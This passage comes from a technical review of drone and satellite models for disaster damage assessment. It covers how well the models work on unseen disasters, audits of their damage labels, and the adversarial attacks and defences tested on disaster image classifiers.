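Suppose an agency sets a minimum score and a model reaches it on all n of the disasters held out for testing. If the model would fail on a fraction q of all disasters, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is therefore

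q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For four disasters, q is 53%, so a model that passed all four tests could still fail on half of all future disasters. Passing on all ten disasters in the collection would lower this limit to 26%, and lowering it to 5% would require passing on 59 disasters.

Even these limits apply only if future disasters resemble the tested ones as much as the tested ones resemble each other. All ten disasters in CRASAR-U-DROIDs happened in the United States, and none was an earthquake or a tsunami, so the calculation gives no limit for an earthquake in Turkey.

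Researchers could learn more from the same ten disasters by testing on each one in turn after training on the other nine. The spread of scores would be more useful to an agency than one pooled figure. A model could do badly on the Mussett Bayou fire, for example, with little effect on its pooled accuracy, because the fire supplied only 3% of the test buildings.

### How far scores fall on unseen events

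Studies of overhead imagery not taken by drones provide the missing comparison between familiar and unfamiliar disasters. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) describes the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, a contest to find and grade damaged buildings. The organisers scored each team twice, once on held-out images from familiar events and once on images from two events the teams had never seen. Every team did far worse on the unseen events. The leaders lost 70 to 86% of their scores, and the team that won on familiar events fell from 0.513 to 0.069.

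The order of the teams also changed, with a rank correlation between the two rounds of only 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Scores on familiar events would therefore have been a poor guide for an agency choosing a model for new ones. Part of the fall in scores came from the contest's rules, which let teams submit up to 20 entries a day and adjust their models to the familiar test set. But the second-place team saw a similar problem in its own checks. Its mean average precision, which measures how well a model finds objects and places boxes around them, fell from 0.267 to 0.148 when the team held out a whole event instead of using an ordinary split.

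A new event of a familiar type should be easier for a model than a new type of disaster. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) tests both cases with satellite images from xBD. It tests a new type by training without any tornadoes and testing on the one in Joplin, Missouri, and it tests new events of a familiar type with an eruption and a wildfire, after training on other eruptions and wildfires. CRASAR-U-DROIDs does not allow the same tests for most hazards, because it has only one tornado, one wildfire and one eruption.

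*GEOID-Flood* (2026), again using satellite images, trains the same network on five collections of earlier images and tests each version on floods from 2026. The version trained on the new, larger collection did best, which suggests that more events and more variety help. Its intersection over union was 0.60 for floodwater and 0.97 for background. A score of 0.60 means that the area marked as flood by both the model and the labels was 60% of the area marked by either. However, retraining all of the network's layers on one of the older collections lowered the flood score from 0.51 to 0.38, so extra training on narrow data can make a model worse on other data.

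These results may not apply exactly to drone images, which show much finer detail. But they are consistent with one another, and *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a review of the satellite work, still lists unseen events and regions as an open difficulty.

### Drone images from another place

Lenka, Kerhalkar and colleagues made an early attempt to test drone models across regions in *Cross-Geography Generalization of Machine Learning Methods for Classification of Flooded Regions* (2022). They trained a small network on one image collection to separate flooded from non-flooded images by texture, then tested it on another. The two collections were FloodNet, from Texas, and the flood images in AIDER, from many places.

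| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIDER | AIDER | 81% |
| AIDER | FloodNet | 71% |
| FloodNet | FloodNet | 68% |
| FloodNet | AIDER | 19% |

The network trained on many places did slightly better in Texas than the one trained there. Elsewhere, the Texas network was only 19% accurate on a yes-or-no question, much worse than tossing a coin, so it had learned something that misled it in the new images. Lenka and colleagues attribute this to FloodNet's small size, but its lack of variety is at least as likely a cause. "Flooded" also meant different things in the two collections. The researchers counted a FloodNet image as flooded if water covered more than 25% of it, but AIDER's labels do not follow that rule.

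Their preferred method groups pixels by colour and texture and compares the groups with a reference picture of floodwater. It looks much better, with an F1 score of 0.89 on AIDER using a reference from FloodNet. But its precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 72% of the test images were floods, so a program that labelled every image a flood would have scored 0.84. The researchers also chose the number of groups and the colour format by comparing accuracy on AIDER, so the method was partly fitted to the region that was supposed to be new.

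Not all later drone studies test on new disasters. *Leveraging Self-Supervised Features for Efficient Flooded Region Identification in UAV Aerial Images* (2025) still trains and tests only on images from Hurricane Harvey.

The largest recent test of a drone damage system on new maps is the May 2026 exercise, which had few damaged buildings. Teams in Florida and Missouri flew drones over their home areas, and a newer version of CLARKE graded the buildings on nine orthomosaics. It reached a micro F1 of 0.834. Micro F1 pools all buildings instead of averaging over classes, and it equals accuracy when every building gets exactly one label.

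The building model's score does not support the conclusion by Manzini and colleagues that it is mature and should work well in new places. They based this on seeing no persistent failures on the 117 buildings in Missouri. Labelling all 320 buildings undamaged would have been correct for roughly 90% of them, a higher share than CLARKE got right. The model made about 53 mistakes, and because only 31 buildings had any damage, at least 22 of those mistakes were on undamaged buildings. The researchers note that the exercise could not test the full damage scale. It showed that the model does not produce widespread false reports of destruction in an intact Missouri town, but not whether it would identify a destroyed house there.

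### Noise, weather and shadow

Even in a familiar place, smoke, rain or a weak video link can make images worse than those in training. Researchers can easily simulate some of these problems on a computer, which lets them change one thing at a time and keep the correct labels.

Ide and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*, do this for smoke detectors with a procedure they call WARP. The cameras stand on the ground at fixed lookout points, so the results apply only indirectly to drones, which move and change height. Despite the word "adversarial", WARP does not search for the most harmful change to an image. It adds random noise or pastes in a small picture of a cloud. The noisy image is

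x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr,

where r is random noise, σ is the spread of the image's own pixel values and a sets the noise level. A larger a also darkens the image.

Ide and Yang compared YOLOv8n, a small convolutional network, with RT-DETR-l, a transformer about ten times as large. At a = 0.21, where people could barely see any change except some dimming, YOLOv8n lost 51% of its mean average precision and RT-DETR-l lost 87%. The transformer began to detect smoke in plain sky, while the convolutional network became more conservative and missed some plumes.

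For the second test, they pasted the cloud into 1,661 images at each of 625 positions, one position at a time. The cloud almost never hid smoke that a model had already found. YOLOv8n's reported rate works out to about nine lost detections in roughly a million trials, and RT-DETR-l lost none.

The paper nevertheless concludes that clouds easily fool both models, citing flip rates of 50% and 34%. But it defines those rates as measuring the opposite change, in which a model misses the smoke in the original image and reports smoke once a cloud is added. The 50% also cannot be right under that definition, because the rate is supposed to be an average over all 1,661 images and YOLOv8n missed smoke in only 165 of them, so it could not exceed 10%. Every test image contains smoke, so the experiment cannot show how often a cloud sets off an alarm when nothing is burning, which is the more pressing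 question for a fire service.

A broader benchmark covers more kinds of degradation but no disasters. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) added four types of noise, fog, rain and snow to aerial and satellite images and ranked many networks on each. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 were the top two object detectors on clean images and under all seven conditions. For networks that label whole images, the ranking on clean images was a poor guide to the ranking on degraded ones. DenseNet-169 came second on clean images but missed the top five under every condition. ResNet-152 fell from first place on clean images to outside the top five in fog, rain and snow, where the transformer Swin-T came first.

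Whether transformers or convolutional networks handle bad images better therefore depends on the task, the training data and the type of degradation, so WARP does not show that transformers are worse in general. Neither study tests motion blur, which is a common problem for a moving drone, and artificial fog only approximates real fog.

Real shadows caused problems in the 2026 exercise. Some teams flew in the early morning or late afternoon, and CLARKE labeled several shaded buildings "un-classified". Its separate road model did much worse. It marked 35% of the road length as damaged, when about 5% was, and on one map it marked nearly 80% as totally destroyed. Manzini and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to road lines that were slightly out of place, but also to shadows, dark tar and trees. They advise pilots to fly around midday or under cloud if they can. That is easy in an exercise,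 but a response team that waits for noon loses some of the speed that makes drones useful.

### Does broad pretraining help?

A vision-language model is trained on a huge range of pictures and text before it is given any drone images. Those pictures probably include earthquakes, mountains and foreign roofs that disaster collections lack, so the model might perform better on a new disaster than one trained on images of a few US hurricanes.

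The eight-model comparison provides some direct evidence about pretraining in general. ScaleMAE is a transformer that can start from weights learned on other overhead images. Pretraining raised its score on the four unseen disasters from 0.310 to 0.382 with one output stage and from 0.119 to 0.175 with another. The first gain is substantial, but the second only brought the model up to random guessing, and both pretrained versions scored well below Attention UNet. Larger networks may also have needed more than the 36 hours of training each model received.

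Ung and colleagues asked four vision-language models to count the buildings in each damage class without any extra training. The table gives the models' R² scores, where 0 is no better than always giving the average count. The last row gives the score of an object detector trained on images of the same hurricane.

| Model | RescueNet (wind and surge damage) | FloodNet (flooding) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
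| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.21 | 0.01 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | −1.45 | 0.76 |
| QwenVL 3 8B | −2.80 | 0.53 |
| Detector trained on the collection | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Broad pretraining seems able to replace local training for flooding, since InternVL beat the trained detector. It could not do so for structural damage, where only GPT-5.1 did better than predicting the average count. The models also ranked differently on the two hurricanes, so results on one disaster again poorly predicted results on the next. Both collections have been public for years, and the models' pretraining data may include some of the images. If so, even these scores are too high.

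Vision models struggle more generally to count and locate things from above. When Ung and colleagues asked the same four models to draw boxes around buildings, three placed almost no boxes accurately. *MM-UAVBench* (2025) tested 16 general models on ordinary low-altitude drone scenes and found accuracies of about 20 to 36% for counting, compared with 50 to 80% for classifying scenes and reading text.

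Results look better on multiple-choice tests. *DisasterBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 29,300 questions about 5,330 drone images of 14 types of disaster scene, including avalanches, lava flows and landslides. Of the 21 models tested, GPT-5 did best, answering 84.8% of the test questions correctly. It scored 93% on questions about what is happening in the scene, but 75% on collapsed buildings and 67% on assessing risks before a disaster.

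These figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues kept only questions on which several strong models, including GPT-5, gave the same answer, with experts settling some of the conflicts. This removed many of the questions that such models find difficult. Second, the questions and their four answer options contain clues to the correct answer. The researchers' own small model scored 72.6% with the images and 57.9% without them, so most of its score did not depend on seeing the disaster. An emergency manager looking at a new flood would not have a list of plausible answers to choose from.

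*Instruct-ICL* (2026), a study on FloodNet, warns that when asked open questions, pretrained models can also give wrong answers backed by reasoning that looks valid, which makes the mistakes harder for a person to catch. *AVERY* (Bhattacharjya, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models are too computationally demanding to run entirely on a drone, so they depend on the network links that disasters tend to break. The commercial models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Tests of the newer models should hold out whole disasters, preferably ones that happened after the model finished training.

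Another option is to label a few images once the disaster has begun. Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Classification of Disaster Imagery with ABHFA-Net*, built a network that classifies images by comparing them with a handful of labelled examples. On AIDER, it was 68.2% accurate with one example per class and 78.3% with five. That is useful for a few minutes of labelling, although the examples came from the same collection as the test images. On MEDIC, a more varied collection of disaster pictures, the network recognised only 40% of normal scenes even with five examples per class, and it mistook peeling walls for damaged infrastructure. Normal scenes vary more than any type of disaster, so five examples cannot cover them.

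## Audits of the damage labels

A damage model's test score measures how often the model agrees with the people who labelled the test images. *Now you see it, Now you don't* lists 11 public collections of overhead images for training damage models, including FloodNet, RescueNet and xBD. In all of them, the labels come from images alone. Official grades come from inspectors who examine the buildings in person, but privacy rules and limits on sharing data between agencies often keep these grades from researchers. If the labels are wrong, a model can learn the mistakes and score well for repeating them.

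### How people labelled CRASAR-U-DROIDs

The researchers cut each drone orthomosaic into tiles of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and laid building outlines from a Microsoft database over them. One annotator then graded every outline in each tile on the Joint Damage Scale.

*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) reports that 179 of the project's 187 annotators, who labelled images from drones, satellites and crewed aircraft, were school students who earned community service hours. They had a lesson of about seven minutes and 45 minutes of live help, then worked unsupervised. On drone images, the median time per outline was two seconds. The original description of the dataset gives a pool of 130 annotators for the drone images, but the 2026 study counts only 55 who labelled the ones it analyses. The larger figure may include people who joined the pool but did little or no labelling.

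At about 3 centimetres per pixel, a tile is roughly 60 metres on each side, so tile edges cut through many buildings. When the pieces of one building received different grades, software kept the most severe grade, which pushed the labels towards higher damage before the final check.

The labels went through two reviews. In the first, a single reviewer approved each tile, corrected it or sent it to another annotator. In the second, a committee inspected the buildings after the software had joined their pieces, and corrected the remaining errors it saw. The table shows how often the committee changed a label and how many of its changes to damage grades were upward.

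| Image source | Changed after the first review | Changed from the annotator's original label | Upward changes after the first review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 6.85% | Unknown | 59.1% |
| Crewed aircraft | 14.05% | 25.27% | 75.3% |
| Satellite | 20.86% | 36.95% | 63.2% |

For drones, 6.85% is about 1,370 of the 20,041 buildings analysed. The researchers did not save the original drone labels before the first reviewers corrected them. For the other two sources, the committee mostly changed labels on buildings that the first reviewer had left alone, so a lone reviewer's mistakes were mostly problems they failed to notice. xBD's labels were checked less thoroughly. Its team looked over all of them for obvious errors, but experts reviewed only a random 4%.

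The committee, like the earlier labelers, saw only images, so its decision does not prove that the earlier label was wrong about the building. Manzini and colleagues therefore treat the final labels as the project's reference, not as verified truth.

### The drone and satellite audit

If overhead images show the real damage, people looking at different images of the same building should usually choose the same grade. *Now you see it, Now you don't* tests this on 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The drone labels came from CRASAR-U-DROIDs. The satellite labels came from 83 annotators, who graded 33,434 views of the same buildings on the same scale. Their labels then went through two rounds of review. Neither the annotators nor the reviewers saw the drone images or labels while they worked.

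The buildings had an average of 2.11 satellite views each, so the researchers tried four rules for choosing which view to compare with the drone label.

| Satellite view used for each building | Label disagreement |
|---|---|
| One that agrees with the drone label, if there is one | 29% |
| The one closest in time to the drone image | 32% |
| The one closest in time to the disaster | 33% |
| One that disagrees with the drone label, if there is one | 36% |

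The audit's headline figure, 29.02%, is the lowest of the four because it uses the satellite view that best matches the drone label. An agency would not know the drone label in advance, so 32% is more realistic.

The researchers also report that the satellite labels understate damage by at least 20.43% relative to the drone labels. That figure appears to describe the surplus of "no damage" labels, because the audit gives the same significance level for both. It should not be read as the share of damaged buildings that satellite images miss.

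The gap was widest for major damage, where the drone labels included 2.2 to 2.3 times as many buildings as the satellite labels. The audit reports this as a satellite shortfall of 120 to 133%, which must be a percentage of the smaller satellite count. The two counts of destroyed buildings did not differ significantly.

A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁴ if both sets of labels came from the same distribution. But that calculation assumes the buildings are independent, and 90% of them were in the path of Hurricane Ian. The audit is strong evidence about Ian but much weaker evidence about hurricanes in general, and it did not cover earthquakes or fires.

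### What follows from the disagreement

Suppose inspectors visited every building and graded it on the same scale. Let g be the share of buildings they would put in each grade, and let d and s be the shares according to the drone and satellite labels. The audit found that

d ≠ s.

Because d and s differ, g can equal at most one of them, so at least one set of labels misstates the overall damage. But g may differ from both, so this does not show that the drone labels are right.

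The same reasoning applies to individual buildings. Where two labels differ, at least one is wrong, so the error rates of the two sets must add up to at least the disagreement:

e_drone + e_satellite ≥ 29.02%.

At least 14.5% of the buildings must therefore have a wrong label in one of the two sets. The comparison gives no upper limit, because two labels can agree and both be wrong.

This argument depends on each building having one correct grade. But the Joint Damage Scale is based on what is visible from above, so an annotator may describe an image correctly and still be wrong about the house. If a few tiles are missing and the satellite image is too coarse to show the gaps, "no damage" is a fair description of the image, but it would be a mistake to treat that label as a fact about the roof.

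The images paired with a label also matter. Some collections in other fields use one label for images of the same place from several sensors. According to the audit, a satellite model trained on drone labels would learn to report more damage than its images can support.

The researchers also question the value of a 10% gain in a model's agreement with its labels, because the gain is smaller than the 29.02% disagreement. This objection goes too far, because if the drone labels are mostly right and the satellite labels cause most of the disagreement, a model that agrees with the drone labels more often has improved. The 0.511 macro F1 on unseen disasters was measured against drone labels, and the audit does not show how much higher or lower it would be against inspectors' grades.

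### Other explanations for the disagreement

Different people labelled the two sets of images, and they may have applied the scale differently. The researchers' main reply is that two satellite views of the same building received different labels in only 7.4% of 16,261 pairs, about a quarter of the rate at which drone and satellite labels disagreed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the committee looked at all the satellite views of a building together when it settled their labels, which probably made the labels more alike. A fairer check would have two separate committees label the same drone images and measure how much they disagree.

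The direction of the difference is better evidence against careless labelling. "No damage" is the most common grade in the collection, so if slips were equally likely for every grade, they would move more buildings out of it than into it. The satellite labels instead have too many buildings in that grade. Random slips alone therefore cannot explain the result, although a consistent difference in how strictly the two groups judged damage could.

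Differences in image dates probably explain little of the disagreement between the drone and satellite labels. The satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone images, long enough for floodwater to drain or for owners to clear debris or cover a roof. The researchers left out one drone map because its flooding differed substantially from that in the satellite images. For the remaining maps, using the satellite view closest to the drone flight instead of the one closest to the disaster lowered the disagreement by only about one percentage point, but with about two views per building, the choice was often limited. Satellite images taken before the drone flight would tend to show more floodwater, which should make their damage grades more severe.

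The difference in resolution would best explain why the drone and satellite counts agree for destroyed buildings but diverge for minor and major damage. A missing roof tile is easy to see in a drone image but fills at most one pixel in a satellite image, where an annotator can still see that a house is gone. Among buildings labeled "minor damage" from drone images, 1.32 times as many were labeled "no damage" as "minor damage" from satellite images.

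Researchers could test this by shrinking the drone images to satellite resolution and asking people to label them again. Manzini and colleagues point out that this test would isolate pixel size but leave out haze, viewing angle and sensor differences. If resolution is the main cause, the drone labels are probably more accurate than the satellite labels for roof damage.

Neither drone nor satellite images show what is under the roof. A house that looks intact from above may have a ground floor ruined by water. Because both kinds of image miss such damage, it cannot explain why their labels differ, but it can make both labels wrong when they agree. The labels match for 71% of buildings, but this figure does not measure how many buildings are labeled correctly. The gap between agreement and accuracy is probably largest in flooded areas.

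### The demolitions after Hurricane Laura

After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in August 2020, people used drone images instead of physical inspections and misjudged the damage, according to *Now you see it, Now you don't*. As a result, repairable houses were demolished, at great cost to the owners and the agencies. The audit cites *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body.

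The report's chapter on lessons learned supports part of this account. Local officials told the report's committee that they intended to end virtual home inspections because inaccurate remote inspections in 2020 and 2021 had caused complications, costs and delays. But the passage is about remote inspections in general and doesn't mention drones or demolitions, so it doesn't confirm the audit's claims about them.

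The officials' loss of trust cannot be attributed to overhead images alone, because remote inspection also took other forms in those years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA moved its damage assessments in Louisiana from in-person to remote, and some residents did not receive money they were eligible for, according to the National Academies. In Alabama, FEMA staff and insurance adjusters worked from photographs taken by the owners.

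Human misreadings caused the demolitions, not a vision model. People saw too much damage, whereas the audit suggests that satellite labels show too little. A model trained on labels with either kind of mistake would learn to repeat it. CRASAR-U-DROIDs includes buildings from Hurricane Laura, and their labels come only from images. A grade from an image may be good enough for deciding which street a crew visits first, because the crew will see the houses for itself, but it is not good enough for deciding to demolish a house.

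### Comparisons with ground inspections

Only inspections can show how many labels are wrong. The audit's researchers knew of no study that had compared people's labels from overhead images with damage grades assigned on the ground, but they found two that had compared automated labels with such grades.

The larger comparison, by Robinson and colleagues, checked a model's output against inspectors' grades for 830 buildings after the 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. It reduced all grades to "damaged" or "not damaged". Average precision, which summarises precision as the alarm threshold is lowered, was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers converted the inspectors' grades. This suggests that a model can separate damaged from undamaged buildings fairly well after a tornado, but it doesn't test whether the model can tell minor from major damage, where the drone and satellite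 labels diverge most. The researchers also matched each inspection to any building within 20 metres, so some grades may belong to a neighbouring building.

The other study found a correlation between satellite radar images and inspections of 172 buildings after the 2020 explosion in Beirut. Each radar pixel covered about 10 by 10 metres, roughly the area of a house, so the result provides little evidence about grades from drone photographs.

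Manzini and Gottron report in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that their institute is doing a more direct comparison of drone data with FEMA's ground assessments from Hurricane Ian, but they give no results. Ian is a good choice because it accounts for two-thirds of the buildings in CRASAR-U-DROIDs.

The labels will not be simple to compare with FEMA's grades, which are "affected", "minor", "major" and "destroyed". Some of these words also appear in the Joint Damage Scale, but nobody has established how the two scales correspond. An inspector might grade a house with a sound roof and a flooded interior "major" while an annotator labels it "minor", even if both followed their instructions. Owners may also have made repairs between the drone flight and the inspection.

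An audit's result also depends on which buildings inspectors visit. If they mainly visit houses whose owners ask for help, their records will include few buildings that look undamaged from above, so comparing the records with the labels will miss many cases where the label is too mild. A random sample would avoid this, and 400 buildings would be enough to estimate the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points.

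### Whether errors fall more heavily on some communities

The audit does not break down its disagreement by income, race or type of housing. There is evidence of unequal treatment later in the process, in decisions on aid. Research cited by the National Academies found that the approval rate for recovery assistance was 13% for Black residents, 28% for Hispanic residents and 45% for White residents. Those figures do not show whether labels from images were less accurate in some neighbourhoods.

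Labels could still add to such gaps. Suppose a storm does equal damage to two neighbourhoods, but a drone maps only one and the agency has to rely on satellite images for the other. If the audit's pattern holds, for every 100 houses labelled "major damage" in the first neighbourhood, only about 45 would be in the second. The second neighbourhood would seem to need less help because no drone flew there. The commanders' choice of where to fly could therefore affect the damage grades as well as the amount of detail.

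Older damage could have the opposite effect. People who spoke to the National Academies committee described elderly residents whose homes were in disrepair before the storms of 2020 and 2021. An annotator who sees only post-storm images may count an old hole in the roof as new damage. Damage grades in poorer neighbourhoods would then be too high, which might bring help sooner but could also put repairable houses at risk of demolition.

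Researchers could begin to test these possibilities now by matching the coordinates of each building in CRASAR-U-DROIDs to census data and checking whether drone and satellite labels disagree more often in some communities. But similar rates of disagreement would not prove that the labels are equally accurate everywhere. If floodwater ruins the interiors of houses in one neighbourhood and leaves the roofs intact, those houses may be labelled "no damage" in both sets, and only inspections would reveal the error.

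## Attacks on the pixels of a disaster image

Unfamiliar roofs, fog and wrong labels cause errors by accident, but someone could also alter an image on purpose to make a model get it wrong. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The change can be too small for a person to notice, so the model could label an image "normal" when a person can still see that the hillside is burning.

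Random noise of the same strength does much less harm. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying every number in an image by a weight and adding up the results. Random noise moves each number up or down, so most of the effects on the score cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose every direction so that the effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with weights of equal size, the attack moves the score about √150,528 ≈ 388 times as far as random noise typically would. A real network behaves roughly like this sum for very small changes.

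### Threat models

An attack result means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A fire service would still get an alert if a fire were labelled "flood", but not if it were labelled "normal".

Mei and colleagues divide attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, a grey-box attacker knows some of this, and a black-box attacker knows none of it. They also separate digital attacks, which change pixel values after the camera takes the picture, from physical attacks, which change the scene itself, for example by adding a printed patch.

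Digital attacks usually have a limit, ε, on how much each pixel value may change. Images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 4/255 therefore allows a change of up to four brightness levels.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. It changes the image in small steps, each of which follows the rule

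x_(t+1) = Proj[ x_t + α · sign(∇J(θ, x_t, y)) ].

- x_t is the image after t steps.
- y is the correct label, and θ stands for the network's weights.
- J is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
- ∇J is the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to raise the loss.
- sign reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same amount.
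- α is the step size.
- Proj, the projection, pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.

With a limit of 4/255, or about 0.0157, and a step of 0.004, a pixel value of 0.500 might rise to 0.504, 0.508 and 0.512 in the first three steps. The fourth would take it to 0.516, but the projection limits it to 0.5157.

Several other attacks are closely related to PGD. The fast gradient sign method takes a single large step. The basic iterative method works like PGD but always starts from the original image, whereas PGD often starts from a random point within the limit. AutoAttack combines several attacks and needs no tuning, so the tester can't weaken it by choosing poor settings.

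### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. Its objective is

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(|δ| ≤ ε) J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is the change to the image, and E is the average over images x and labels y from the training data D. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change within the limit that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

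Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD. With ten PGD steps, every attacked image needs ten extra gradient calculations. These calculations slow down only the training. The finished network classifies an image as fast as an ordinary one, so Kose and Zhou are mistaken when they warn, in *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, that more steps would slow down the model on a drone.

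### The experiment on disaster images

Kose and Zhou tested both the attack and the defence on the ResNet-50 network that correctly labelled 93.25% of 400 clean AIDERv2 images. They had trained it on 3,200 other images and validated it on 400 more. They ran white-box PGD with all 45 combinations of three perturbation limits, five step sizes and three step counts.

Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to between 21% and 31.25%. The researchers then trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images as a defence, which gave an accuracy of 91% on clean images and between 75% and 87.2% under attack. The table gives some of the combinations.

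| Step size | Steps | Limit | Ordinary network | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 4/255 | 31.00% | 87.2% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 8/255 | 31.00% | 86.5% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 16/255 | 31.00% | 85.1% |
| 0.020 | 10 | 4/255 | 31.25% | 82.5% |
| 0.008 | 20 | 16/255 | 22.50% | 78.8% |
| 0.010 | 30 | 16/255 | 21.00% | 76.2% |
| 0.020 | 30 | 16/255 | 22.25% | 75.0% |

Kose and Zhou show convincingly that an ordinary disaster classifier fails on most images when an attacker knows its weights, even if the change to each image is nearly invisible. They also conclude that adversarial training makes such classifiers suitable for safety-critical use, but their evidence for that is much weaker.

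### Signs of a weak attack

The ordinary network scored 31.00% at all three limits when the attack took ten steps of 0.001. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most 0.01, which is below the smallest limit of 0.0157, so the limits had no effect and the three attacks were identical. Likewise, with 20 and 30 steps of that size, the limits of 8/255 and 16/255 gave identical scores. These matches suggest that the attack always started from the original image, because random starting points would have differed between the limits.

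The largest step size, 0.020, exceeds the smallest limit, so the first step moves a pixel value to one end of its allowed range, and later steps are too large to adjust it finely. This probably explains why a step size of 0.020 did worse than 0.004 at that limit.

A more serious problem is that the ordinary network's accuracy never fell far below 25%, the score for guessing among four classes. An attacker who knows the weights and the correct label should be able to push accuracy well below that, since any of three wrong labels counts as a success. A strong attack usually drives accuracy towards zero. In this experiment, raising the limit from 4/255 to 16/255 and tripling the number of steps lowered accuracy by only a few points.

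One possible explanation is that the network gave nearly every attacked image the same label, which would result in 25% accuracy on a balanced test set. Another is a fault in the attack code. Accuracy for each class under attack would help distinguish between these explanations, but Kose and Zhou report class results only for clean images.

The defended scores are only upper limits on the network's worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may find changes that PGD missed. They were also still falling when the attack stopped. With a step of 0.004 and a limit of 16/255, accuracy fell from 83.2% after 10 steps to 80.3% after 20 and 78.5% after 30. A hundred steps would probably have lowered it further.

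### Problems in the defended scores

With 400 test images, each score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and any accuracy from a single run must be a multiple of 0.25%. The defended score of 85.1% is not, because 340 correct images would give 85.0% and 341 would give 85.25%. At least four other defended scores have the same problem. These scores could be averages over several runs, but the paper does not mention repeated runs.

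The attack with ten steps of 0.001 also gave three different scores for the defended network (87.2%, 86.5% and 85.1%), although the limit could not have affected it. If Kose and Zhou attacked one network three times from the same starting images, the scores should have been identical, as they were for the ordinary network. Separately trained networks could explain the difference, and the paper describes training one for each combination of settings. But chance variation in training should then have disturbed the pattern somewhere, and all 45 defended scores fall without exception as the limit, step size or number of steps rises.

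The paper also reports 30 adversarially trained models, although its settings give 3 × 5 × 3 = 45. It misprints the size of AIDERv2 as 167,723 images, while the Hugging Face data card lists 16,723. The misprint does not affect the results, since the experiment used only 4,000 images. The scores need checking with the original code before an agency relies on them.

### What the defence costs on clean images

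Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.25 points, which Kose and Zhou call a minor and expected drop, but the results for individual classes are less reassuring.

| Clean test images | Errors before the defence | Errors after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake (100) | 4 | 6 |
| Fire (100) | 2 | 8 |
| Flood (100) | 2 | 9 |
| Normal (100) | 19 | 13 |

Errors on disaster images rose from 8 to 23, while errors on normal images fell. False fire alarms dropped from about 19 to 10. The defended network might therefore seem better on a routine patrol, where almost every image is normal, but miss more fires.

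These counts are small and come from only one defended network, so another training run might give a different balance. An agency would still have to weigh a possible increase in missed fires on every flight against protection from an attack that may never happen.

### Stronger attacks on other aerial classifiers

Other experiments confirm that white-box attacks can push accuracy close to zero, but their images show land-use scenes, such as airports, forests and car parks, instead of disasters.

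Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked eight convolutional networks on two such collections. They counted only images that a network had labelled correctly before the attack. PGD fooled ResNet-50 on all of those images in both collections, while the attacks in the disaster experiment succeeded on about 66 to 77% by the same measure. Zhuang and colleagues do not state their limit on pixel changes, so larger changes may explain part of the difference.

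Mei and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 23 classifiers, and even the most robust fell below 0.05% accuracy. In *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023), iterative attacks reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%.

These tasks have 21 to 44 classes, compared with four in AIDERv2, so an attacker has more wrong labels to aim for. That may make them somewhat easier to attack, but it seems unlikely to explain why a fifth or more of the disaster images survived every setting.

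Targeted attacks work almost as well. PGD produced the label that Zhuang and colleagues had chosen in 98% of attempts on one collection and 99.8% on the other. An attacker with a fire classifier's weights could therefore probably make it label a fire "normal" rather than just any wrong class. The AIDERv2 experiment covers only untargeted attacks, and its published results don't show whether attacked fires were classified as floods or normal scenes.

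### Adversarial fog

Zhuang and colleagues' own attack, FogFool, hides the change in artificial fog. It generates a cloudy pattern and blends it into the photograph, with 60% of each pixel's value coming from the fog and 40% from the original. It then adjusts the pattern in 20 gradient steps, smoothing it each time to keep it looking natural.

The fog in this attack is plainly visible, but a person may mistake it for weather. Its pattern mattered far more than its density. Most networks kept over 90% of their normal accuracy on images with equally dense fog that had not been adjusted, while the adjusted fog fooled them on about 97% of images in one collection and nearly 100% in the other.

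The adjustments are also surprisingly small. Each step moves the fog pattern by at most 1/255, and only 48% of that movement reaches the final image because of the blending. Apart from the effect of smoothing, 20 steps can change a pixel by at most

20 × 0.48 / 255 ≈ 9.6/255,

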